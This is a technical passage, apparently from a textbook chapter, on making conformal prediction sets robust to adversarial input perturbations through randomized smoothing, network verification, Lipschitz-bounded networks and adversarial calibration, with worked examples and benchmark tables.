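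Small adversarial changes to inputs can sharply reduce the coverage of conformal prediction that has no protection against them. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) attacked ordinary split conformal prediction that was set to achieve 90 percent coverage. Coverage fell to 27 percent on CIFAR-10, 29 percent on CIFAR-100 and 38 percent on ImageNet. The attacks moved the CIFAR images by a distance of at most 0.125 and the ImageNet photographs by at most 0.25. A distance of 0.125, spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image, changes each value by about 0.2 percent of the brightness range.

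### A margin for the worst score

If the clinic knows that no permitted change can raise an answer's nonconformity score by more than M, it can add M to its threshold, just as the admissions officer added 0.1 to hers. With the higher threshold, the set for the altered photograph contains the true condition whenever the ordinary set for the original photograph does.

Suppose the threshold is 0.88, which admits answers with a probability of at least 12 percent, and M is 0.05. The model gives melanoma 14 percent on the original photograph, and the rival's changes lower this to 9 percent. Melanoma's score rises from 0.86 to 0.91, which is above the old threshold but below the new one of 0.93, so melanoma stays in the set. The drawback is that every answer with at least 7 percent now enters the set, even if no one has altered the photograph.

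The margin doesn't have to be the same for every answer. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) describe two more general versions. In the first, the clinic keeps the old threshold but replaces each candidate answer's score with the lowest score it could have at any photograph within distance r of the one received. The unaltered photograph is one of these, so the answer's score there can't be lower than this minimum. In the second, the clinic replaces each calibration score with the highest value an attacker could give it, and computes the threshold from these scores. The second version needs one calculation per calibration example, all done in advance, while the first needs one for every possible answer to every new input, or 1,000 for each ImageNet photograph.

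Both versions require a limit on how fast the score can change as the input changes, but a neural network's output can change abruptly. Some methods derive a limit from the network's weights. A user with black-box access can't see the weights, so she has to get a limit by changing the inputs she sends.

### What random noise guarantees

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input before the model sees it. Suppose the clinic adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, then asks a yes-or-no question about the model's output, such as whether melanoma scores below the threshold. Let p be the probability of "yes" over the random noise. If an attacker moves the photograph by a distance of at most r, the probability of "yes" is still at least

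Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The bound comes from comparing two clouds of noisy copies.

1. The noisy copies of the original photograph form a cloud around it, and those of the altered photograph form an identical cloud whose centre is up to r away.
2. The clinic knows only that the answer is "yes" for a share p of the first cloud. In the worst case, these "yes" points are the ones that are rarest in the second cloud compared with the first.
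3. For Gaussian noise, how rare a point is in this sense depends only on its position along the line between the two centres. The worst "yes" region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to that line.
4. Measured along the line in units of σ, the first cloud has a standard normal distribution, so the boundary must lie at Φ⁻¹(p) for the region to contain a share p. The second centre is r/σ closer to the boundary, so the region contains a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) of the second cloud.

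If the answer is "yes" for 90 percent of noisy copies and r is half of σ, the answer is still "yes" for at least 78 percent after the attack. This bound holds for any model and any number of pixels, so it suits black boxes.

### One noisy copy per photograph

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) describes the simplest way to use the bound. The method adds noise once to each calibration photograph and once to each new one, then runs split conformal prediction as usual. Because the noise affects all the photographs in the same way, the scores remain exchangeable and unaltered photographs get the usual coverage.

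Whether the set contains the true condition is itself a yes-or-no question, so the smoothing bound applies to coverage directly. To keep a coverage of 1 − α under attack, the clinic calibrates for a coverage of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ).

The table applies this to a 90 percent guarantee. The last column gives the average number of answers per set in a test with σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

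| r/σ | Coverage to calibrate for | Calibration examples needed for a finite threshold | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 26 | 3.74 |
| 1 | 98.9% | 88 | 5.30 |
| 1.5 | 99.7% | about 370 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 99.95% | about 1,900 | not reported |

The clinic's 99 photographs would be enough for the first two rows. The threshold would be the 97th smallest score in the first row and the 99th smallest, which is the largest, in the second.

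The sets in the third row jump to ten answers because the experiment had too few calibration examples. It used about 205 images, a tenth of the 2,048 available, but needed about 370. Those images were enough for an 85 percent guarantee at the same distance, with sets that contained 6.28 answers on average. A larger calibration set would probably have given informative sets at 90 percent as well.

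The proof must account for differences in coverage from one photograph to another. Suppose that, over the random noise, the sets contain the true condition 80 percent of the time for half of the patients and always for the other half, for an average of 90 percent. With r/σ = 0.5, an attack can lower the first group's coverage to 63 percent but can't lower the second's, so the average is at least 82 percent. If every patient started at 90 percent, the bound would be 78 percent. Because the bound is a convex function of p, variation between patients can only raise the average bound, so the clinic can safely apply the formula to average coverage. The same proof works for numerical predictions, such as the delivery robot's distance estimates.

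The guarantee averages over the noise, so the attacker must not know the noise in advance. If the noise were fixed, an attacker could look for changes that exploit it. With fresh noise each time, though, the same photograph can get different sets. If the rival can submit it twenty times and pass on only the worst result, the doctor may well see a set that misses the true condition, even though 90 percent of the sets contain it.

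### Averages over many noisy copies

Earlier methods reduce this randomness by averaging the score over many noisy copies of each input. The smoothing bound also holds for the average of any score between 0 and 1, so Gendler and colleagues apply Φ⁻¹ to the average score. An attacker can raise the transformed score by at most r/σ, so they add r/σ to the transformed threshold. For a threshold of 0.88 and r/σ = 0.5, the new threshold is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.88) + 0.5), or 0.953 on the original scale. An answer then needs an average probability of 4.7 percent to enter the set, instead of 12 percent.

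They averaged over 256 noisy copies of each CIFAR image and 64 of each ImageNet photograph, and coverage under attack was slightly above the 90 percent target. Most of the improvement came from adding noise and training on noisy images. When they smoothed the scores but left the threshold unchanged, coverage under attack was already between 87 and 88 percent.

The guarantee assumes that the clinic knows the exact average over all possible noise, but 256 copies give only an estimate. Gendler and colleagues left a correction for this error to future work. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) shows that without such a correction the guarantee is invalid in practice. An obvious correction is to bound the error in every calibration score, but all the bounds have to hold at once. With 10,000 calibration examples and independent bounds that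 each hold with 99.9 percent probability, the chance that all of them hold is about 1 in 22,000.

Yan and colleagues instead treat the estimated average itself as the score. The clinic computes it in the same way for every photograph, so the usual coverage guarantee holds without any correction. Error bounds are then necessary only for the new photograph, once for its unaltered version and once for the altered one. Each bound fails with a small probability β, and for N noisy copies its width is

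√(ln(1/β) / 2N).

With β = 0.001 and N = 256, the margin is 0.116. The clinic adds it to the threshold, applies the smoothing bound, and then adds it again. With r/σ = 0.5, any original threshold above about 0.64 ends up higher than every possible score, so the clinic's threshold of 0.88 would admit all 40 skin conditions. In the experiments, the corrected version of the 2022 method likewise returned all 10, 100 or 1,000 classes for every image.

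To get useful sets, Yan and colleagues change the score before smoothing it. They replace it with its rank among 500 additional labelled examples, scaled from 0 to 1, and then stretch the ranks sharply around 0.9, so that 0.89 becomes 0.02 and 0.91 becomes 0.98. Few scores then lie near the threshold, so raising the threshold adds fewer answers. The sets shrank to 2.29 answers on CIFAR-10 and 26 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet they shrank to 59 with a tighter error bound. Using more noisy copies also shrinks the sets, with diminishing returns. On CIFAR-10, going from 256 to 4,096 copies took sixteen times as many queries and reduced the average set from 2.29 answers to 1.82.

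An average also leaves out useful information. Suppose one answer scores 0.5 on every noisy copy, while another scores 0 on half of the copies and 1 on the other half. Both average 0.5, so with r/σ = 0.5 the bound for averages allows an attacker to raise either one to 0.69. But the attacker can't raise the first answer's score at all, because the noisy copies of the altered photograph come from the same range of possible images, all of which the model scores at 0.5.

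Zargarbashi and colleagues use this for altered test inputs in their 2024 paper. They divide the range of scores into bins. At each boundary, they measure how often the noisy scores fall below it and apply the smoothing bound. This gives tighter limits than the average alone, so the sets are smaller. But the method needed thousands of noisy copies per image. With 2,000 copies and a 90 percent target on ImageNet, it still returned all 1,000 classes once the researchers corrected for sampling error.

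### Counting yes and no

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, reduce the number of copies by turning each noisy score into a yes or a no. An answer enters the set if its score passes a fixed cut-off on a large enough share of the noisy copies. Suppose the required share is 60 percent. The clinic chooses the cut-off so that the true condition reaches this share for 90 percent of the calibration photographs. An attack with r/σ = 0.5 can lower a share of 60 percent to no less than

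Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − 0.5) = 0.40,

so the clinic accepts every answer that passes on at least 40 percent of the copies. This single calculation serves every photograph and every answer, whereas the 2024 method needs at least one certificate for each calibration or test example.

Counting also makes sampling errors easier to control. If all of 150 noisy copies pass, the true share of passing copies is at least 0.001^(1/150), or 95.5 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence. This bound comes from an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes. The general formula for averages that Yan and colleagues use gives only 84.8 percent. On CIFAR-10, about 150 copies per image were enough for small sets, compared with about 10,000 in earlier work.

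The two 2025 papers and Yan and colleagues report the following results for CIFAR-10, all with a 90 percent guarantee, σ = 0.25 and a distance of about 0.12.

| Method | Queries per image | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (2022), corrected for sampling error | 256 | 10.00 |
| Average of a stretched score (2024) | 256 | 2.29 |
| Whole distribution of scores (2024) | 2,000 | 2.18 |
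| Yes-or-no counts (March 2025) | 2,000 | 1.95 |
| One noisy copy (June 2025) | 1 | 2.65 |

The comparison isn't entirely even, because Yan and colleagues used more than 5,000 labelled images for calibration and for adjusting the score, while the other researchers used at most about 250. The yes-or-no method also did better than the whole-distribution method at larger distances. With σ = 0.25 and a distance of 0.5, its sets contained 3.5 answers, compared with 7.8 for the older method.

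The single-copy method gives somewhat larger sets, about as large as those of the yes-or-no method with 64 to 128 copies, but it is much faster. With a large image model, processing 1,000 ImageNet photographs took 33 seconds with one copy each and 71 minutes with 128. A user limited to a few queries per photograph can therefore use them on a better model. Zargarbashi and colleagues don't claim that one copy beats many when computing power is unlimited.

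An average set size can also mislead when there are many classes. A method that returns one answer for half the photographs and all 1,000 for the rest averages about 500, but it may be more useful than one that always returns 100. With a smaller model on ImageNet, the single-copy sets averaged 14 answers at a distance of 0.06, and 43 percent had five or fewer.

### How much noise the model tolerates

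More noise protects against larger changes but hides more of the image. In Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's tests at a distance of 0.06, the sets grew from 1.5 to 2.4 answers as the noise level σ rose from 0.12 to 0.5. At a distance of 0.75, only the highest noise level gave informative sets.

These results come from models trained on equally noisy images. A model trained with σ = 0.12 but used with σ = 0.5 produced sets averaging 8.8 of the ten possible answers at a distance of 0.06. Coverage still held, but sets that large are almost useless.

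This is a practical problem for customers with black-box access, who can't retrain the model. They can, however, put a second model in front of it to remove the noise. In the tests with large image models, a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, cleaned each noisy photograph before a standard classifier labelled it. The smoothing bound still holds because it applies to the two models together as a single black box.

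### Proxy certificates

Sometimes the user only needs assurance that an attacker hasn't changed the model's answer, rather than a prediction set. An ordinary smoothing certificate provides this for one input at a time. The method finds the label the model gives most often to noisy copies of the input, then estimates how often the model gives it. If the label is common enough, the smoothing bound proves that no change to the input within distance r can replace it.

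Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, start from a certificate that uses 2,000 queries per input, 50 to find the label and 1,950 to certify it. They replace the 1,950 certification queries with a proxy test, which the label passes if the model's confidence on a single noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold.

To set this threshold, they run the full certificate on a few hundred unaltered inputs, which don't need labels. A false approval occurs when the proxy approves an input whose label an attacker has changed. This can happen only with inputs that the full certificate rejects. They use conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from misses to other kinds of loss, to choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves these rejected inputs rarely enough. False approvals then make up at most 5 percent of all inputs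 on average, whatever changes the attacker makes within distance r.

The table shows the results on ImageNet with σ = 0.5.

| Distance r | Share certified with 1,950 queries | Share approved by the proxy with one query | False approvals measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | no result | no result |

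Finding the label still takes 50 queries, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51. The proxy has no result at a distance of 0.75 for the same reason that the single-copy sets became uninformative there. To keep false approvals below 5 percent under attack, their rate on unaltered inputs must be below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 1.5), or 0.08 percent. Showing this takes about 1,200 calibration inputs, but the researchers used only 200 to 500. A version that uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration input avoids this limit. With a larger model, it approved 39 percent of inputs at that distance, compared with 60 percent for the full certificate.

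The proxy's guarantee is weaker than that of the full certificate, which holds for each input it approves, apart from a small chance of sampling error. The proxy's 5 percent is an average over all inputs, including those it rejects. If it approves 56 percent of inputs, an attacker could have changed up to 9 percent of the approved labels. The rate can also be higher for particular classes, and the guarantee fails if the attacker can choose which inputs arrive.

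The proxy is therefore best suited to sorting large numbers of inputs. A company could accept the answers the proxy approves and run the full certificate on the rest. At a distance of 0.14, this cut the average number of certification queries per input from 1,950 to 779 and certified 72.4 percent of the inputs. That is more than the 70.1 percent certified by the full certificate alone, because the proxy approves some inputs that the full certificate rejects. Even a 5 percent rate of false approvals would be too high for the delivery robot, which should stop once the chance of an obstacle reaches 2 percent.

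### Attackers who make larger changes

Real attackers have no reason to stay within a small distance. A rival can crop a photograph, change its lighting or put a sticker on the skin next to the rash. On a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, a 20-by-20-pixel sticker that changes each pixel value it covers by half the brightness range moves the image by a distance of about 17, while the largest distance in the experiments above was 0.75.

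A small distance also excludes some changes that people would overlook. The attacks on confidence scores by Galil and El-Yaniv changed pixel values by at most 0.5 percent of the brightness range. Changing every value in a photograph of this size by 0.5 percent adds up to a distance of 1.9, and changing every value by 2 percent, which the skin clinic's threat model might allow, adds up to 7.8. Guaranteeing 90 percent coverage at that distance with r/σ = 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of nearly eight times the brightness range, which would leave nothing of the picture.

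The objection is right about the numbers, and a developer shouldn't describe a certificate for a distance of 0.25 as protection against attackers in general. Gendler and colleagues warn that their sets may lose coverage if the attack exceeds the assumed distance, and they advise users to check whether the assumption is reasonable.

The guarantee weakens gradually when an attacker changes an input by more than the calibration allowed for. Suppose the clinic uses the single-copy method and calibrates for r/σ = 1, so it aims for 98.9 percent coverage. If the attacker moves a photograph by 1.5σ, coverage is still at least 78 percent, and at 2σ it is at least 61 percent. These are worst cases over all possible models, and the attacks researchers have tried usually do less harm.

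The certificate also covers every attack within the certified distance, including those that nobody has invented yet. Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that lack a proof, using stronger attacks or attacks designed for the particular defence. A certificate for a small distance gives modest protection, but that protection holds against any attacker who stays within the distance.

The guarantee covers only altered inputs, and this restriction may matter more than the limit on distance. Smoothing does not protect against a rival who refers many patients with old phones, because their photographs are unaltered. The clinic would also need separate thresholds for different groups of patients, or limits on how many it accepts from one source.

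### Text and other discrete data

Methods for text measure distance by the number of edits and randomly change words, because adding Gaussian noise to a sentence makes no sense. They also have to account for the direction of the edits. If an attacker can insert words, the clinic has to consider every text it could get by deleting words from the one it received, because the original is one of them.

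Zargarbashi and colleagues tested proxy certificates on news reports that a language model sorted into four topics. The attacker could insert a few tokens anywhere in each report.

| Tokens inserted | Share certified by the full certificate | Share approved by the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

False approvals stayed below 5 percent throughout. But anyone who can write to a chatbot can add a whole sentence, which is far outside these limits. The certificates also apply to choosing a topic from a fixed list, not to free-form answers, where changing a few words may leave the meaning intact or reverse it.

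In 2024, Zargarbashi and colleagues developed prediction sets with a similar guarantee for inputs made up of zeros and ones. The noise flips each digit at random, with different probabilities for zeros and ones, and the threat model sets separate limits on how many zeros an attacker may change to ones and how many ones to zeros. Researchers have tested the method on a network of linked documents, but Zargarbashi and Bojchevski caution that these tests provide little evidence about real attacks. The model had seen the whole unaltered network during training, so a defender could in principle achieve perfect robustness by remembering it.

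## Verification, Lipschitz bounds and training for robust coverage

A clinic that can only query a model has to use noisy copies of the input to estimate how far an attacker could move an answer's nonconformity score. A developer who can read the network's weights can calculate a limit on this movement, and one who trains the network can also make the scores move less.

### Verifying the network's output

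Verification software takes a network, an input and a distance, and calculates lower and upper bounds on each output for all inputs within that distance. The simplest method starts with the range of each pixel and calculates the range of each unit, layer by layer. These bounds are always valid but may be too wide. Suppose a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units copy it, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but software that tracks only the ranges gives −0.2 to 0.2. More precise methods, such as CROWN, also track roughly how each unit depends on the input. Exact methods are too slow for large networks.

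*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues, 2024) uses these limits to calculate either the lowest score each answer could have near a new input or the highest score an attacker could give each calibration example.

In the test-time version, suppose the skin clinic's threshold admits answers with a probability of at least 12 percent, and the model gives melanoma 9 percent on the photograph the clinic receives. The software calculates an upper bound on the probability the model would give melanoma on any photograph within distance r. If the bound is 15 percent, the clinic includes melanoma in the prediction set. If it is 11 percent, the clinic can safely leave melanoma out.

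The calibration version sets the threshold from the worst-case calibration scores. A new patient's worst-case score ranks among them in the usual way, and the score on the altered photograph can't exceed that worst-case score, so the clinic can use ordinary scores for new patients.

Verifying one image took about 0.5 seconds with a small CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds with a larger CIFAR-100 network. The calibration version has to verify all the calibration images once for each distance, which would take about nine hours for 4,500 images with the larger network. The test-time version takes 7.2 seconds for every new image with that network, but the clinic can choose a larger distance for photographs from a source it distrusts.

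The table gives average set sizes for a 90 percent coverage target, with coverage under attack in brackets. The attacks moved CIFAR-10 images by at most 0.03 and images from the other datasets by at most 0.02. TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 1.72 (87.8%) | 6.7 (89.0%) | 38.2 (88.6%) |
| Verification at test time | 4.45 (98.6%) | 22.5 (97.1%) | 72.5 (95.8%) |
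| Verification at calibration | 5.02 (99.5%) | 23.7 (98.3%) | 77.8 (96.5%) |

The attack lowered coverage by only one or two percentage points, but guarding against it roughly doubled or tripled the size of the prediction sets. A stronger attack might lower coverage further, which would justify some of the increase. The rest comes from bounds that are too loose, and Jeary and colleagues expect these bounds to become useless on large networks.

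Jeary and colleagues also report that smoothing with a stretched score gave larger sets, averaging 8.36 answers on CIFAR-10. But Yan and colleagues had obtained an average of 2.29 with that method at four times the distance and the same ratio of distance to noise. Yan and colleagues had trained their networks on noisy images and Jeary and colleagues had not, so the comparison depends heavily on the networks.

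Verification also handles limits on the change to each pixel. When an attacker could change every CIFAR-10 pixel value by 0.1 percent of the brightness range, the test-time sets averaged 2.26 answers. The method also works for numerical predictions. Jeary and colleagues predicted a range for the total reward in a simulated game where agents try to reach a landmark and avoid an opponent. Changing each input by up to 0.04 lowered the coverage of ordinary intervals to 74.5 percent. Test-time verification raised coverage to 98.5 percent, with intervals about 75 percent longer.

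### Networks that change slowly

If the nonconformity score has Lipschitz constant L, moving an input by a distance r can raise the score by at most L × r, so the clinic can use L × r as the margin on its threshold.

For an ordinary network, a safe value of L is easy to calculate but usually far too large. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, the whole network can stretch it by at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024 times. The true L may be much smaller, because the layers seldom all stretch the same change by the maximum amount. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, therefore build networks from layers that can't stretch distances, so L is 1 for each output.

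The outputs still have to become scores. For an answer with output f, they use

s = 1 − sigmoid((f − b)/T),

where the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, b is its midpoint and T sets how gradually it rises. The curve's steepest slope is 1/(4T), so this is the score's Lipschitz constant.

With T = 0.1, L is 2.5. At a distance of 0.03 the margin is 2.5 × 0.03 = 0.075, which raises a threshold of 0.88 to 0.955. An answer then needs a sigmoid value of only 0.045 to enter the set, instead of 0.12. This margin is larger than necessary because the curve is much flatter at 0.12 than at its midpoint. The attacker can lower the output f by at most 0.03, which reduces a sigmoid value of 0.12 to 0.092, so a threshold of 0.908 is enough.

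This requires no noisy copies or verification software. Because the margin is the same for every photograph, the clinic can apply it at calibration or at test time with the same result.

On CIFAR-10, the sets of Massena and colleagues averaged 1.72 answers at a distance of 0.03, compared with 4.45 for test-time verification. The choice of score also mattered, since the same network averaged 2.38 answers with the usual softmax probabilities. Some of the improvement may come from network size, because the Lipschitz network had 25 million parameters, while the verified one had only two convolutional layers and two others. Verification can't easily use a larger network, because its bounds get looser as networks grow.

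On ImageNet, the prediction sets averaged 111 of the 1,000 classes at a distance of 0.02 and took 0.012 seconds per image. A smoothing method with 1,024 noisy copies took 7.9 seconds per image and returned every class. The test put smoothing at a disadvantage because it used only 200 calibration images and a network with standard training. The single-copy smoothing method, tested with a different model, averaged 14 classes at three times the distance.

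The main drawback is that the developer has to train a special network. In a small test, the constrained layers added 10 to 20 percent to training time. The constraint can also reduce accuracy, and Massena and colleagues' method doesn't cover separate limits on each pixel. Standard attention layers, which most language models use, have no Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs.

### What an undefended set still guarantees

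A developer may prefer to keep the ordinary, smaller prediction sets and find out how much an attacker could reduce their coverage. Massena and colleagues prove a lower limit on the coverage that remains under attack, which holds for every attack strength at once. Computing it requires a second set of labelled examples, separate from the calibration set, and a way to calculate worst-case scores.

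1. Calibrate as usual and keep the ordinary threshold.
2. For each of the m new examples, calculate the highest score that an attacker could give the true answer at distance r.
3. Count the examples whose worst-case score is still below the threshold. No attack within distance r can make their sets miss.
4. Lower this share slightly to allow for chance in the choice of examples.

The share can only fall as r grows, and with m examples it can fall at most m times. The proof therefore only has to control the error at m − 1 distances to cover all the distances between them. This makes the correction larger than for a single distance, but the developer doesn't have to guess how strong the attacker will be.

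Suppose 4,300 of 5,000 examples, or 86 percent, pass at a distance of 0.05. If we allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that any part of the curve is wrong, the guaranteed coverage at this distance is about 83 percent. The developer can then report 90 percent coverage on unaltered inputs and at least 83 percent under any attack up to 0.05, without adding answers to the sets.

The new examples have to be separate from the calibration data, because reusing that data makes the result too optimistic. Massena and colleagues found this mistake in earlier bounds by Gendler and colleagues and by Zargarbashi and colleagues. Those bounds treated a number calculated from the calibration data as if it had been fixed in advance.

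The result gives someone who adds no defence a known limit on the loss of coverage. The delivery robot's operator could compare that limit with the miss rate at which the robot should stop. But a customer who buys an ordinary model can't calculate tight worst-case scores, and a loose calculation may guarantee almost nothing. On CIFAR-10, Lipschitz networks gave higher guaranteed coverage than CROWN did on its smaller network.

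### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the training images and teaches the network to classify the altered versions. The goal is usually accuracy, but in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025) aim for small prediction sets instead.

Their attack looks for the change to an image that maximizes

Σ sigmoid((f_k − f_y)/T),

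where f_k is the network's output for answer k and f_y is its output for the true answer. The sum roughly counts the answers that score at least as well as the true one. Any threshold that admits the true answer must admit these as well, so the attacker can enlarge the sets without knowing the threshold or α. The training method then adjusts the network to keep the sets small on images attacked in this way.

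On CIFAR-10, when this attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 (about 3 percent) of the brightness range, the new method's sets averaged 3.11 answers, compared with 4.02 for TRADES, an established form of adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 the two were almost equal, at 32.1 and 32.3, and TRADES did better against some other attacks. The new method also took about five times as long to train on CIFAR-10.

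Coverage stayed near 90 percent throughout, but Bao and colleagues had attacked the calibration images as well as the test images. Attacking both the same way keeps them exchangeable, so the ordinary rank argument applies. That argument gives no guarantee if the real attacker uses a different method or strength.

### Calibrating on attacked images

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the calibration images at a strength of 8/255 of the brightness range and varied the attack strength during training and testing. The table shows coverage on CIFAR-10 with a 90 percent target, with strengths in units of 1/255.

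| Strength in training | Coverage at test strength 2 | At 8 | At 14 | Average set size at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 7.97 |
| 4 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.38 |
| 8 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.71 |
| 12 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.11 |
| 16 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.46 |

When the attacks were equally strong in testing and calibration, coverage was close to 90 percent for every network, as expected from the rank argument. Training against attacks made the prediction sets much smaller.

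Qian and Xing suggest that a developer who doesn't know the attacker's strength could accept a range of coverage, such as 88 to 92 percent. Their theory, an approximation for small changes, predicts that coverage falls steadily as the attack gets stronger. Each calibration strength should therefore keep coverage within the range for some interval of attack strengths. The network trained at strength 8 stayed within the range at every test strength from 2 to 14.

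The last two rows contradict this theory, because coverage was lowest under the weakest attack. A likely explanation is that all the attacks took a single step in a direction that depends on the correct label. A network trained on strong attacks of this kind can learn to recognize the correct label from the alteration. It then does very well on strongly attacked images, which makes the threshold too strict for images that were altered less. An attacker could defeat such a network by changing the image less. The tests started at strength 2, so coverage for patients with unaltered photographs might be below 67 percent.

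### A list of possible attacks

Taking the largest threshold from a list of possible conditions also works for a list of attacks. *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* (Luo, Bao and colleagues, 2024) combines this with a choice between several networks, most of them trained against a particular attack.

Choosing which network to use can be treated as a game in which the attacker wants large prediction sets and the defender wants small ones. Suppose network A's sets average two answers under one attack and five under another, while network B's average four and three. The attacker can force an average of five if the defender always uses A, and four if the defender always uses B. If the defender picks A at random a quarter of the time and B otherwise, the average is 3.5 under either attack. In experiments on medical images, however,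 the best strategy was often to use a single robust network.

The coverage proof of Luo and colleagues applies to each listed attack on its own, but not to an attacker who picks the most harmful one for each photograph. If two attacks each cause misses for a different 10 percent of patients, choosing between them patient by patient causes misses for 20 percent. The developer could prevent this by taking each calibration photograph's highest score under any listed attack and setting the threshold from those scores. An attack that isn't on the list could still lower coverage. Changes designed against the defender's actual network would count as a new attack, because the attacker in the game designs them against the ordinary network.

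### Protection against most changes

*Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, a 2023 paper by Ghosh and colleagues, weakens the requirement that prediction sets withstand every change within distance r. As Jeary and colleagues explain, the sets have to withstand only a given share of changes drawn from a chosen probability distribution.

The method takes a quantile twice. For each calibration photograph, the clinic could draw many random changes and find the score that 95 percent of the altered versions stay below. It would then set the threshold so that this score is below it for 95 percent of patients. When a random patient's photograph is randomly changed, the set still contains the true condition at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, of the time.

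This suits sensor noise, but an attacker doesn't choose changes at random. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, and a random change of length r typically moves it only about r/55 in any particular direction, because √3,072 is about 55. An attacker can move it the full distance r in whichever direction raises the score fastest. Sets that withstand nearly all random changes may therefore fail against a deliberate one. Massena and colleagues class the method as uncertified unless one makes assumptions about how the attacker chooses changes.

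### Comparing the methods

The table compares methods tested on CIFAR-10 with a 90 percent target. The smoothing row gives the result for yes-or-no counts.

| Method | Attacks covered by the guarantee | Access needed | Largest change tested here | Average set size | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Any within the distance | Queries | Distance of about 0.12 | 1.95 | 2,000 queries per image |
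| Verification at test time | Any within the distance | Weights | Distance of 0.03 | 4.45 | About 0.5 seconds per new image |
| Verification at calibration | Any within the distance | Weights | Distance of 0.03 | 5.02 | About 0.5 seconds per calibration image |
| Lipschitz network | Any within the distance | Control of training | Distance of 0.03 | 1.72 | 10 to 20 percent more training time |
| Training for small sets | Only the attack used in calibration | Control of training | 8/255 per pixel | 3.11 | About five times the training time of TRADES |
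| Calibration on attacked images | Only the attack used in calibration | Weights; control of training for small sets | 8/255 per pixel | 2.71 | One attack step per calibration image, plus adversarial training |

The set sizes can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different networks and attacks. The closest comparison is between verification and Lipschitz networks, because Massena and colleagues used the same data split and distances as Jeary and colleagues, though with a larger network. The smoothing result covers four times their distance, with a network trained on noisy images.

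The last two methods face much larger changes than the verification tests did. Changing each of an image's 3,072 values by 8/255 moves the image a distance of about 1.7, nearly sixty times the 0.03 in those tests. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, the verification result with sets averaging 2.26 answers allowed changes only about one thirtieth of 8/255. A developer who expects changes of 8/255 can get fairly small sets by training and calibrating against them, but the 90 percent figure then depends on having guessed the attack correctly.

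## Coverage over time when outcomes may be chosen by an adversary

A developer who learns the true answer after every case doesn't have to predict the attack, because the misses show when the threshold is too low. Suppose the skin clinic's patients arrive one at a time. The clinic issues a prediction set for each patient, and a laboratory reports the diagnosis before the next one arrives. The population may change without warning, or a rival may choose each patient after studying all the earlier results.

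Reweighting and limits on the shift don't help here, because nobody knows what the shift will be. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that in this setting online methods offer the weaker guarantee of average coverage over the whole sequence of cases.

### Forecasts against an opponent

The idea goes back to work on probability forecasts. Suppose a forecaster uses a deterministic rule to forecast the chance of rain each day, and an opponent who knows the rule controls the weather. The opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and keeps it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, so no deterministic rule can be calibrated against this opponent.

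In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated in the long run even when an opponent chooses the weather, provided the opponent chooses before seeing the random choice. One method uses only forecasts that are multiples of 10 percent. Suppose that it has rained on three more days than the 40 percent forecasts implied, and on one day fewer than the 50 percent forecasts implied. The forecaster now says 40 percent with probability 1/4 and 50 percent with probability 3/4. Rain would increase the error at 40 percent and reduce the error at 50 percent, and a dry day would do the opposite. With these odds, the sum of the squared errors rises by about 0.4 on average whether it rains or not, so the opponent gains almost nothing from choosing the weather. Even though the forecaster knows nothing about weather, the forecasts match the observed frequencies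 in the long run to within roughly the spacing between allowed forecasts.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Prediction sets have an advantage over forecasts, because the clinic can always avoid a miss by listing every condition. This makes a deterministic rule sufficient for long-run coverage. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose widening the sets after a miss and narrowing them slightly after a hit. The clinic replaces the fixed miscoverage level α with a level α_t that changes from case to case:

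α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

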